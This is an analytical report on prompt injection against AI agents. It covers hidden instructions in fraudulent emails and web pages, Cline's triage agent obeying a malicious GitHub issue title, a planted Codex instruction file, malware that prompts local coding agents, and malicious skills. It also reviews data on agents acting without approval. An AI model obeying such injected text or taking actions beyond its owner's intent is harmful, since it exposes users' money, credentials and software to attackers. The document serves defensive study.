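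The case changes the sceptical argument in one respect, because at least one group of criminals has now gone beyond proofs of concept and written instructions for email agents as part of a real fraud. As recently as July, *Notes from Underground*, by Proofpoint, another email security company, said that the company's researchers had yet to see hidden instructions in email "with regularity or at large scale". A single campaign doesn't contradict that, and it could easily fall within the 1% that Bertiger and Wescott allowed for.

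### Why the criminals wrote for people as well

Barracuda, which also sells email security, reported a similar case on 7 October. As Mascellino describes it, the email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain. Its attachment was password-protected, which kept ordinary scanners from inspecting it, and the message included the password. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malware.

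The email's hidden instruction was aimed at recipients who overlooked the message. It could lead their AI assistant to summarize the email as legitimate or urgent, so that they would go back and open it. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino doesn't mention any victims or any assistant that followed the instruction.

Barracuda also describes an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false urgent task to its summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then send the next payment to the criminal. Barracuda lists this as a real-world example, but it too is evidence only of an attempt.

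Todd Thiemann, an analyst quoted in TechRepublic's *Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents*, describes prompt injection as manipulating "machine reasoning rather than human behavior". The October emails tried to manipulate both, so each could have succeeded without an agent if the recipient had believed the visible message.

This suggests that the criminals still expected to earn most of their money by deceiving people. Someone who believed that agents now handled most controllers' mail would have had little reason to invent a discount deadline. The criminals behind the $88,000 invoices also did some research on their targets, which would have been wasted effort if they were relying on a few extra words to an agent. Neither campaign asked an agent to pay anyone, perhaps because the senders assumed that few agents can make payments or that those that can would refuse.

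The attackers' choices don't show how confident they were that agents would obey. A criminal might make an addition this easy for a small chance of success, or just to see what happens. An outside observer couldn't distinguish such an experiment from a considered decision to target agents.

Adding the hidden instruction and invisible characters made the invoice less likely to reach the controller, as assumed in the invoice example. Sublime's detector checked for ordinary signs of fraud, such as a first-time sender, a suspicious request for money and a false email thread, and the additions gave it two more signals.

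The false thread, by contrast, could mislead both a person and an AI agent, since Forcepoint's forged conversations had also fooled an AI summariser. Fraudsters used such threads against people long before email assistants existed, so they may already be sending messages that mislead agents without intending to. A search for hidden instructions would not find these messages.

Trent expects the October technique to spread, and points out that criminals took up QR codes and fraudulent calendar invitations after these became profitable. The comparison holds only if the October technique is profitable too, and nobody has shown that the hidden instruction brought in any extra payments.

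### Websites that ask agents to pay

Criminals have been more direct on the web. Zscaler, which sells security for web traffic, had found two campaigns by early July 2026 and describes them in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

The first used a page that posed as documentation for a programming library. It was full of search terms so that an agent fixing a software problem might find it. The page claimed that the developer needed a licence, which cost $3 by card or about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. Hidden text presented the payment to agents as a routine step. Anyone who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake access key.

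The page also offered the licence to human visitors, so this was another combined attack. Zscaler traced the page to an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The account had ten projects that led to similar pages, on subjects including restaurant bookings, limited-edition trainers and visa applications. Whoever made them seems to have been testing several kinds of errand that people might give an agent.

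Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 different models. The test used no real money and set no spending limit. The agent paid when it ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro or either of two older Llama models from Meta. Those four are 15% of the models tested, but that figure doesn't measure how often attacks succeed against agents in use, because Zscaler counts each model once, however many people use it, and few real agents can spend without a limit.

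OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that the two campaigns resulted in "financial losses". Zscaler's report doesn't support that claim, and the entry's text is labelled as AI-generated.

Zscaler found that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the 0.0012 ether the page requested. Zscaler suggests that the attacker had used the same wallet in earlier attacks. SC Media also reports that none of the payments matched the requested amount. There is therefore no evidence that the page led an agent to pay.

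Checking the wallet can't rule out card payments, which would appear only in the card processor's records. Zscaler may also have added to the confusion by writing that its tests demonstrated "measurable real-world impact", although it ran them in a closed environment. The campaign is an attempted attack that agents complied with in laboratory tests, but there is no known loss.

Amit Banker, a director of security research at Zscaler, told SC Media that the low price may have been deliberate. A payment of a few dollars is less likely to set off a fraud alert and stays within the spending limits owners typically give their agents.

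But a low price also makes it hard to earn much from the fraud. The criminal would need more than 29,000 payments of $3 to match one $88,000 invoice. If agents obeyed at the 15% rate from Zscaler's test, about 2,200 would have to visit the page to bring in $1,000. Each of those agents would need a way to pay and a reason to look up a library that doesn't exist.

In the second campaign, a fake site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The hidden text instructed models to present the fake address as the official one. The agent would thus direct people who trusted its answer to the fake site.

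Zscaler also tested 26 models on this page. None accepted the fake when they could compare it with the real DeBank site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it read the page alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it read the page alone. An agent that looks up a company's known web address before judging a new one would therefore be much harder to fool.

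### Agents with their own wallets

An agent that holds cryptocurrency would be a better target than a coding assistant with a few dollars to spend. A thief who gets the agent to send money doesn't need a money mule, and no bank can reverse the transfer. If the agent also acts on public posts, any stranger can send it a request, and its owner may not notice the request until the money is gone.

In 2024, a player won $47,000 in real money from the Freysa agent. The agent complied, but this was not theft because the organisers had invited people to try. Players also wrote to Freysa directly and knew what it was guarding, whereas a thief looking for agents on a social network would have to work out which ones control a wallet and what they are allowed to do with it.

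Thefts from such agents should be easier to confirm than thefts through a mailbox. The blockchain publicly records the time, amount and receiving address of each cryptocurrency transfer. An investigator can compare these with the post that requested the money and check whether the thief sent any of it back. Zscaler used this kind of record to see that the payments didn't match its case.

The blockchain doesn't show why an agent paid, though. A thief who stole the owner's password and ordered the transfer would leave the same entry as one who deceived the agent with a post. To count a loss as prompt injection, an investigator also needs the agent's log, or at least the post and the agent's reply to it.

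Estimates of how many people have been harmed are rough. *Cómo pueden los ataques de inyección de prompts por correo electrónico dirigirse* (2026), by Darktrace, which sells security monitoring, put the number of confirmed victims at only a handful as of May 2026. That count covers all types of prompt injection but only confirmed cases, so it probably misses victims who never found out.

According to TechInformed, a Proofpoint survey found that among organisations that had had an AI-related incident, 53% saw threat activity in AI assistants or agents. That percentage leaves out every organisation without an incident, and "threat activity" is a much looser term than compliance because it could include attacks that the assistant ignored.

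### Injection tools for sale

Criminals also discuss these attacks with each other, and some have begun to sell tools for them. Proofpoint's July research describes tools advertised on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at around $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain injected instructions. In the examples Proofpoint saw, the instructions were meant to make an agent send out spreadsheets, upload data or find passwords in local files.

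These tools attack agents, which makes them better evidence of a shift than most news about AI on criminal forums. They also follow published research closely. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated calendar attacks on Gemini in 2025, and the calendar tool uses the same general method. Criminals already sent calendar invitations with phishing links, but the victim had to click them. With the new tool, an assistant might read the instruction while summarising the day's meetings, even if the user never accepted the invitation.

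An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, but not that the product works. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental. It considered it debatable whether an agent would even process the instruction in one sample PDF, because of where the seller had put it. Some techniques, such as placing injections in online advertisements, were still only planned.

Criminals often divide up the work, so someone with a tool that could bring in $88,000 invoices might rent it out rather than keep it and get rich. The phishing service Tycoon, for instance, supplied the tools and left its affiliates to send the fraudulent messages. A seller may also prefer a steady income to the risk of handling stolen money.

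Rented tools could matter even if they are mediocre, because they remove much of the development cost that leads criminals to put off new methods. A fraudster can try one for $150 a month, and a single $88,000 payment, before the money mules' share is deducted, would cover the subscription for almost 49 years. However, the seller can't supply agents that obey, and vendors can also subscribe to the tool, or study its output, and train their filters on it.

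Proofpoint also speculates that more criminals haven't started attacking AI systems because they have too little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people remains "highly effective". It expects more of them to do so as more such systems come into use. The explanation matches the economic argument for delay, but Proofpoint doesn't claim to have heard it from criminals.

Later accounts of the tools don't add independent evidence. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, gives the same $150 price and the same four kinds of tool, all from Proofpoint's research. He adds that Proofpoint had not established that anyone was using the techniques widely. Readers of several such articles could easily mistake one company's findings for several separate discoveries.

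### Forum talk about AI in general

Most of the AI products on criminal forums help criminals attack people and computers. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports a surge in AI tools for cybercrime on the dark web, citing Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon. The security company Sophos (2026) found criminals selling access to Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, as well as forum channels devoted to writing prompts and to jailbreaking. In one case, a group used AI agents to work out how to get past security software before deploying ransomware. Sophos says this work would have taken a human developer weeks.

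The criminals discussing jailbreaking on these forums are manipulating a model they use themselves, not attacking someone else's agent. The skill might carry over to prompt injection, although a jailbreaker gets feedback that a fraudster writing to a stranger's assistant usually lacks.

The same distinction applies to a figure that the security company Bitsight published in October. Talk about AI agents on criminal forums rose by 67%, according to *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026). The article's main example is a hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid AI service. The tool's users have an agent search for targets, and the keys' owners are billed for it.

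That tool is an agent working for criminals. Bitsight's count would include forum posts about how to run one as well as posts about how to hijack a company's email assistant. The 67% rise is good evidence that criminals are interested in agents, but we can't use it to estimate how many of them want to attack agents.

Criminals don't seem to use AI against people especially well. Proofpoint's *2026* (2026), a December review subtitled "The Year of AI Slop", describes the use of AI in email attacks as much sloppier than the warnings had suggested. If careless messages still bring in money, the people who send them have little reason to learn how a particular company's agent handles its invoices. A working tool that they could rent to do this for them would remove part of that obstacle.

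## Case reports: coding agents and stolen credentials

Coding agents write, test and repair software, and criminals have good reasons to attack them before they attack office assistants. Coding agents read a lot of text from strangers, including bug reports, documentation and packages (ready-made code that programmers install from public libraries). They also run commands, which few email assistants can do. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, adds that such an agent inherits the developer's privileges and can act with little or no human review. Nobody may be watching an agent that runs in an automated pipeline, which tests and publishes software whenever something changes.

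The machines coding agents run on also hold tokens, which are credentials that let one program log in to another without a password. A thief can use a stolen token immediately and doesn't need a money mule. The stolen AI keys in Bitsight's October report are one example. Supply-chain attacks reach victims through software they install. Stealing credentials or other secrets was the main aim in about 52.5% of the incidents in Rubrik Zero Labs research cited in *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026).

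But criminals can already get these credentials by deceiving people. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists several cases that began when someone phished a package's maintainer.

Three kinds of attack on coding agents are also easy to confuse. An attacker may get in through an injected instruction. Ordinary malware may get in another way and then give instructions to an agent it finds on the machine. Or a person may install a malicious add-on. Malware and malicious add-ons would still be a problem if no model ever followed an injected instruction.

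### Cline: a bug report that an agent obeyed

Cline is a coding agent developed publicly on GitHub, where anyone can report a problem by opening an "issue". In December 2025, its makers set up a second agent, based on Claude, to sort these reports. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, this second agent could run commands while analysing an issue from any GitHub user. It couldn't change Cline's code, but it shared stored files with the process that published new releases, so someone who controlled the agent could go on to steal the publishing credentials.

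The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until he published his findings on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes. Its staff also tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages.

On 17 February, somebody used the token that was still active to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed up for about eight hours. The altered version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline reports that the release contained no malicious code and that nobody took user data, but doesn't say how many people installed it. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands.

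*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) traced the theft to an issue that appeared on 28 January, before Khan went public, with an instruction for the sorting agent in its title. Part of this account is a reconstruction, because Bargury couldn't recover the attacker's scripts, which had disappeared from GitHub. If the account is right, the case reaches all three levels of evidence: someone planted an instruction, an agent obeyed it, and Cline lost control of a credential that let a stranger publish software in its name. None of the known email or web frauds aimed at agents reached all three.

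The attacker was probably a bug-bounty hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in return for rewards, rather than a criminal. Bargury reaches this conclusion with high confidence. The same account had just attacked a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for such hunters. The software it added to Cline was harmless, although a thief with the same token could have published malware. Releasing altered software to real users goes well beyond normal bounty hunting, so the motive remains somewhat uncertain.

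The attacker also reused wording that Khan had already tested, an advantage that someone writing to a stranger's mailbox lacks. Khan says in a statement in the AI Incident Database that he tested the weakness on a copy of the project, not on Cline's own repository. But the copy was public. By Bargury's timeline, the attacker copied Cline's repository and opened the malicious issue 12 minutes later.

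Even without Khan's tests, an attacker could have learned a lot from the repository, because a public project's settings can show which agent reads the issues and what it is allowed to do. Teams in the LLMail-Inject contest failed many times before they beat a detector, but an attacker can practise on a private copy, where failures alert no one and have little consequence.

Cline concludes that letting a model run commands while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access" (the ability to run commands). *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes a similar weakness in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

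### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

A case from October 2026 offers better evidence of criminal intent. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes a file that the company found in a customer's Downloads folder. Developers often keep a file of instructions for coding agents in a project folder, and the agents read it automatically. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes but included an instruction for Codex to install a package from a known malware campaign. Codex was following the file when Forever's product blocked the installation, before any malicious code ran.

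An agent outside a laboratory obeyed an instruction that a criminal had apparently written, and nobody suffered a loss. The evidence comes from a single machine and from the company that sells the product that stopped the attack. Forever warns that websites can save files to that folder without asking, and it demonstrated such an attack, but it doesn't know how this file got there.

Forever's researchers then repeated the attack in an isolated environment. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), Codex ran the program that the file specified in more than 90% of attempts. The researchers also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, which changed its settings as instructed in about half of the tests.

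These rates are far higher than those in developers' own injection tests, probably because agents are supposed to obey instruction files. Training a model to ignore instructions from strangers doesn't help much if the software presents a stranger's file as if it came from the owner.

Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. About half of Forever's customers had run a coding agent in that folder, though companies that buy this kind of product may use agents more than most. Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents worked as designed. The two companies could still make their agents ask before following an unfamiliar file, but users would then have one more approval request to click through.

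Other attackers may be exploring the same area. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, quotes Amazon's view that attackers are "beginning to probe AI-based code systems". That description fits the Downloads case, which was an attempt on one known machine with no sign yet of a large campaign.

### Malware that gives orders to an agent

Two well-known incidents from 2025 involved malicious prompts, but neither attacker used prompt injection to get in. *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, by the cloud security company Wiz, more accurately describes both as malware that calls an AI system on the victim's machine.

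The target in July was Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that programmers add to the editor VS Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an attacker used an overly permissive token to add code to the extension's public repository, and that version 1.84.0 included this code. Tenable describes the code as designed to call the Q agent. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) says the code's commands were intended to delete users' files and cloud resources.

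A syntax error kept the code from working, and AWS reports that the code changed nothing in customers' systems. AWS doesn't say how many people had installed the extension. It replaced the credentials, withdrew the affected version and released a clean one. The attacker would have gained nothing from deleting files unless the aim was blackmail or sabotage.

Amazon Q also had separate prompt injection flaws. AWS responded in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) to a security blog's demonstrations that the agent could run some commands without a person's confirmation. The user first had to have a chat open and direct the agent to a malicious file.

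The August incident did far more damage. Nx is a tool for building software, with about six million installations a week. In *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' own account, Strumpflohner describes how attackers put commands in the title of a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. An ordinary script in the Nx pipeline ran those commands, and the attackers then stole the project's npm token. They later published malicious versions of several Nx packages, which stayed up for four hours.

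In both the Nx attack and the attack on Cline five months later, a stranger wrote text in a title field and an automated process acted on it. But no language model processed the title at Nx. The flaw was closer to SQL injection, and programmers can fix it completely by never treating the title as code. Pipelines were exposed to strangers' text before they included agents, and adding an agent that can run commands exposes them again in a way that is harder to fix.

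The Nx malware searched each victim's machine for tokens and other secrets. It also prompted any copy of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q it found there to look for sensitive files, with the usual approvals switched off. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) reports that the malware ran mostly on developers' own machines but sometimes in build pipelines.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked, including over 2,000 different credentials that investigators verified. In a second phase, someone used the leaked GitHub tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. About 500 more repositories from a single organisation appeared two days later.

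The agents contributed little to the theft. About half of the victims had one of the three AI tools, and Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of Gemini's attempts failed because it could search only its own working folder. The attacker used at least three versions of the instructions, but overall the AI tools took data in under a quarter of cases. In Wiz's sample of over a thousand victims, the files the AI tools selected contained fewer than 100 valid credentials, so ordinary code did most of the stealing. Safety's *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* also found that the AI part of the attack often didn't work.

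Malware that can already run commands has little need for an agent's help. Wiz suggests that attackers might want it anyway because a model is flexible and may avoid detection, though relying on one also gives the malware more ways to fail. A 2026 worm called Miasma used coding agents in a simpler way that didn't require a model to follow instructions. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes how the worm wrote itself into the settings of tools including Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor, so that it could start again when a developer opened a folder.

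Almost 90% of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the leaked files, even though the victims were programmers. A thief would have had plenty of time to use them. The share that worked fell to about 5% only after GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk.

It is unclear whether anyone made money from the attack. The malware posted the secrets publicly on the victims' GitHub accounts, where any criminal could take them, which would have lowered their resale value. Wiz thinks the attacker chose this method to avoid running a server that investigators might trace. Wiz saw no theft of cryptocurrency, although the first version of the AI instructions was written to find digital wallets.

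Nx has since replaced its npm tokens with a system that ties publishing to its own pipeline. A person must now approve each release and any pipeline run that an outside contributor starts.

### Add-ons that people install themselves

Agents can also pick up malicious instructions through "skills", small add-ons that tell an agent how to do a particular task and which tools to use. The security company ESET (2026) scanned skills from popular repositories between March and May 2026:

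| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Skills scanned | 60,000 | almost 900,000 |
| Suspicious | about 10,000 | over 25,000 |
| Blocked as malicious | about 600 | over 3,000 |

The number of malicious skills, which better reflects how much criminals are producing, grew fivefold. Their share of all the skills scanned, which better reflects the risk of installing a skill at random, fell from about 1% to 0.3%. Neither trend is very certain, because the early scans may have covered a different mix of repositories.

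"Malicious" is a broad category here. Some of the blocked skills were tools for breaking into networks, which an attacker might install on purpose. Palmer (2026) notes in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that some skills are offered openly to attackers, while others target unsuspecting users. ESET also blocked a video-evaluation skill, partly because its developers could later change it to steal the user's key to an AI service. ESET doesn't report how many people installed any of these skills or lost anything, so the figures measure attempts at most.

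Skills, which are add-ons for agents, can contain prompt injection, and ESET found some that overrode the user's instructions. But the attacker first has to persuade a person to install the skill, much as with a fake browser extension, so the attack depends on social engineering. The agent then has little basis for flagging the skill, because its owner chose it.

Even users who choose extensions carefully may receive a tampered one. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, and stayed there for about 11 hours. It was listed under Anthropic's verified account, and Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, so some users probably received it without doing anything. Cursor's *Security notice* states that Anthropic had not developed this version and that it affected at most 5,000 users.

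The case involved two AI companies. The extension ran ordinary malicious code as soon as it loaded, so the attacker didn't have to fool a model. It sent the attacker details of the computer and tried to set up remote access. That attempt would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. Cursor removed the extension, temporarily closed the whole marketplace and replaced its keys. By 2 November, neither company had explained how the attacker was able to publish the extension.

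### How much carries over to office assistants

Criminal prompt injection seems more likely to start with coding agents than with email assistants, though none of these cases shows a criminal making money from it. The basic conditions for an attack are the same for both. An assistant that sorts a company's support inbox does much the same job as Cline's agent did with bug reports. Strangers can write to it, and it may have access to something valuable and may act without anyone's approval.

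An attacker can reach many more people through one obedient coding agent than through a hijacked office assistant, which normally exposes only one company. In the earlier invoice example, 100,000 emails led 50 agents to obey. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker opens one issue on each of 200 public projects whose agents can expose their publishing credentials. If 1% of the agents obey, the attacker gets two publishing tokens. If each tampered release reaches 500 machines before it is removed, the 200 issues produce 1,000 victims. There may not be 200 such projects, and developers may notice the attempts. But if one release can reach this many machines, an attacker has reason to spend days on a single project.

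Criminals who attack office assistants could also use the market for stolen credentials. Business mailboxes contain credentials too, as the experiment on Enron's email showed. A criminal could have an office assistant search for them and avoid having to get a payment through a bank. Some of the tools Proofpoint found for sale already target passwords in local files.

Programmers also leave more records than most victims. Bargury recovered a deleted issue from a public archive, and Cline's staff compared every release from the period with its source code. A small firm whose email assistant forwarded the wrong file would have no comparable records to examine. The gap in attacks between coding agents and office assistants may therefore be smaller than it seems.

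Malware that gives orders to an agent is less of a worry for assistants that run on a vendor's servers. Malware on an office computer can often read the mailbox without an agent's help. Malicious skills are a more immediate risk, because many are written for general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw, which can send email and make purchases. ESET describes a skill called Credit Claw that lets an agent shop on Amazon and Shopify. ESET doesn't call it malicious, but warns that a harmful update could quietly redirect the goods to an attacker. Most office workers probably wouldn't read a skill's instructions before installing it, though a programmer might.

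## Usage data and forecasts: how many agents act unattended

To profit from attacking office assistants, a criminal needs mailboxes where an agent reads strangers' messages, can reach something valuable and acts without a person's approval. Several companies published figures in 2026 about one of these conditions, but none covered all three, so any estimate of how many such mailboxes exist has to combine numbers from different groups of people.

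### Having an assistant and letting it act

Microsoft's figures are the most useful starting point because they cover both its assistant and all its business customers. In July, Microsoft (2026) reported over 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant involved in EchoLeak. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, puts that at roughly 7% of commercial Microsoft 365 users and notes that the number was 20 million a quarter earlier. By October, Microsoft 365 had 470 million paid seats (Redmond, 2026, *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*). Microsoft gave no new Copilot user number that month, but daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). If paid seats grew as fast, Copilot would now have about 45 million, or just under 10% of Microsoft 365 seats.

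Many of these people only ask Copilot for summaries and drafts. Microsoft's products that do more are new. Cowork, which carries out multi-step tasks, became generally available in June, and Autopilots, which include an always-on personal agent, appeared in the same quarter. Microsoft said in July that thousands of customers were paying for Cowork based on usage, but a customer can be a company of any size. It also said that companies had registered nearly 40 million agents in Agent 365, its system for managing them, but didn't say how many can read email.

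Surveys disagree widely on how many workers have built agents or automations. In *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026) from Section, a company that sells AI training, 69% of workers said their employer had taken some step towards agents, but only 16% used the agentic tools they had, and 13% had built an automation. Clutch, a directory of business service providers, surveyed over 1,100 full-time workers in September. According to *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026), 64% of them had tried to build an agent and 95% of those had succeeded, which is 61% of all respondents.

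The gap between 13% and 61% is too large to be explained by three months of growth. Part of it may come from confusion about the word "agent", since fewer than 10% of the workers in Section's report could say roughly what one is. Someone who has saved instructions for a chatbot might tell Clutch that they have built an agent.

### Approval by habit

The best evidence on approval comes from usage records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Some of that rise may be due to selection, because people who distrust an agent are less likely to use it 750 times.

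Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. Watching can work well for a long programming task, but it gives less protection against an injected instruction to forward one email, which an agent can carry out in seconds.

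Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Claude classified the calls and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to do something irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But because this is a share of calls, not agents, it would be 0.8% even if every agent opened 124 messages and then sent one reply.

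That study's data end in early 2026. By August, Anthropic was reporting that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. It had also tested approval fatigue through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 testers who thought they were in a coding study and replaced one of their permission prompts with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

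The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real owner, and Anthropic was arguing for a new product setting. Even so, a person who clicks "approve" all day does little to stop an attacker.

Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans from 14 August, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. A vendor can therefore remove the human approval step from many agents within weeks, far faster than users' habits change. The automated check still reviews what these agents do, so an attacker has to get the payload past it, which may be harder than getting it past a tired owner.

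### What managers report

Surveys of companies cover more kinds of work than Anthropic's records do, but they rely on what managers believe. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. The research firm Vanson Bourne ran the survey, apparently for the consultancy Avanade. In it, 59% of respondents said their teams' chatbots and virtual agents could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. Those actions could range from telling a customer a shop's opening hours to paying an invoice. The figure was 56% for robotic process automation, which often just repeats a fixed sequence of steps.

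Companies can also reduce agents' autonomy. VentureBeat asked organisations with autonomous agents whether they let the agents change live software after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. Plumb (2026) reports in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that the share answering yes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Such a large drop in one month may mostly reflect who answered. A June survey of 1,100 technology workers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that use of agents had risen sharply while most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy, according to Salivio (2026) in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*.

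### Access to files and money

Many agents still have access to little that a criminal would want. In Salesforce's *New survey finds data gap limits workplace value as AI adoption accelerates*, conducted with YouGov, 76% of workers said their preferred AI tools lacked access to company data or the context of their work. Box's *Agentic AI is here* reports that 96% of organisations think agents need company content, but only 36% have connected them to it for many uses. Salesforce and Box both sell ways to connect agents to company data, so they benefit from reporting a gap. If they succeed in closing it, attackers will have more data to target.

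Companies that do connect agents don't always check what the agents can access. Syskit, which sells management software for Microsoft 365, found that only 43% of organisations with agents there had completed a permission review (Poireault, 2026, *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*). In Clutch's survey, about a third of workers who had built agents said the agents could see financial records. Nearly half of the workers with agents said theirs had sent something it shouldn't have, such as an email, so evidently many of these agents can send messages.

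There is hardly any data on agents that can make payments. Finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent of the tool calls in Anthropic's study, and those calls include ones from agents that only look up a price or a balance. Some agents appeared to trade cryptocurrency on their own, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

The consultancy EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Such decisions could include paying a supplier or changing a delivery schedule. The article also reports that 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.

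### A rough estimate for business mailboxes

These figures allow a very rough estimate of how many business mailboxes have an agent that can act without a person's approval. The low estimate starts with paid Copilot seats in July. It assumes that 16% of those users let an agent do tasks, as in Section's survey, and that 20% of that group approve everything automatically, the same share as among new Claude Code users. The high estimate starts with the 61% of workers in Clutch's survey who had built an agent. It then uses the survey's 20% figure for those who used agents to draft email or manage an inbox, and assumes that 59% of those agents need no approval, the figure managers gave Vanson Bourne for chatbots and virtual agents.

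| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Have an assistant or agent | 6.4% | 61% |
| Use it for tasks (low) or email (high) | 16% | 20% |
| Let it act without approval | 20% | 59% |
| Share of all mailboxes | 0.2% | 7% |

The estimates range from about 0.2% to 7% of mailboxes. The high figure is probably much too high, because it counts agents that only draft email and relies on a survey in which implausibly many workers said they had built agents. The low figure leaves out people who connect ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to their mail. About 1% is a reasonable guess, but it is only a guess.

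Even the low figure may be too high for agents that start work as soon as a message arrives. Most of the usage data cover people who give an agent a task and then leave it to work, and always-on office agents have been widely available for only a few months.

In the earlier invoice example, which used invented figures, adding an instruction became worthwhile once capable agents read 7.5% of mailboxes if the agent had to pay the invoice, or 1.5% if it only had to forward it. The range is below 7.5% but includes 1.5%. If the criminals behind the October invoices had made the same calculation, forwarding would have seemed the better choice.

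The estimate can't be extended to payments, because that would require knowing the share of mailboxes in which an agent can pay a new recipient in response to a stranger's message without anyone approving it. Vendors could probably work this out from the permissions their customers have granted, but they don't appear to have published it. An average across all mailboxes also might not hold for the targets of a criminal who writes only to finance departments, where agents may be more or less common than elsewhere.

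The share is likely to grow, though it's hard to say how fast. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), based on nearly 9,000 regular users of AI, reports that the integration of agents into workflows has more than doubled since 2025. If the low estimate of 0.2% doubled every year, it would reach 7.5% in about five years. If it grew as fast as Copilot's daily users, who increased more than fivefold in the year to October, it would get there in a little over two years. Millward reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects office workers to take up pay-by-use agents more slowly than programmers have.

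### What the forecasters predict

The most widely quoted forecast comes from the technology research and advisory firm Gartner, whose *Emerging Tech Impact Radar* predicts that through 2029, over half of successful attacks on AI agents "will exploit access control issues", with direct or indirect prompt injection as the way in. The forecast covers only the mix of successful attacks on agents, so it doesn't predict that prompt injection will overtake phishing. If 20 attacks on agents succeeded worldwide and 11 of them fitted the description, the forecast would be correct, even if criminals carried out millions of frauds against people in the same period.

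The reasoning behind the forecast is plausible, because injection is the obvious way to reach an agent from outside, and Syskit's finding suggests that many agents have access that no one has checked. But the forecast will be hard to verify, because crime statistics would miss many of these attacks. Gartner (2026) repeated it in August, when it also predicted that spending on securing AI would rise from $2.8 billion in 2026 to almost $4.8 billion in 2027. Those sums reflect how worried companies are, and that may not match how often criminals attack them.

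Gartner also expects criminals to go on deceiving people. In March 2025, it predicted that by 2027 AI agents would halve the time criminals need to exploit exposed accounts (Gartner, 2025). Criminals would use the agents to try stolen passwords and to deceive people with imitated voices. In June 2026, Gartner listed four critical threats and recommended, among other measures, stronger identity checks for people who join online meetings, to guard against impersonation (Gartner, 2026).

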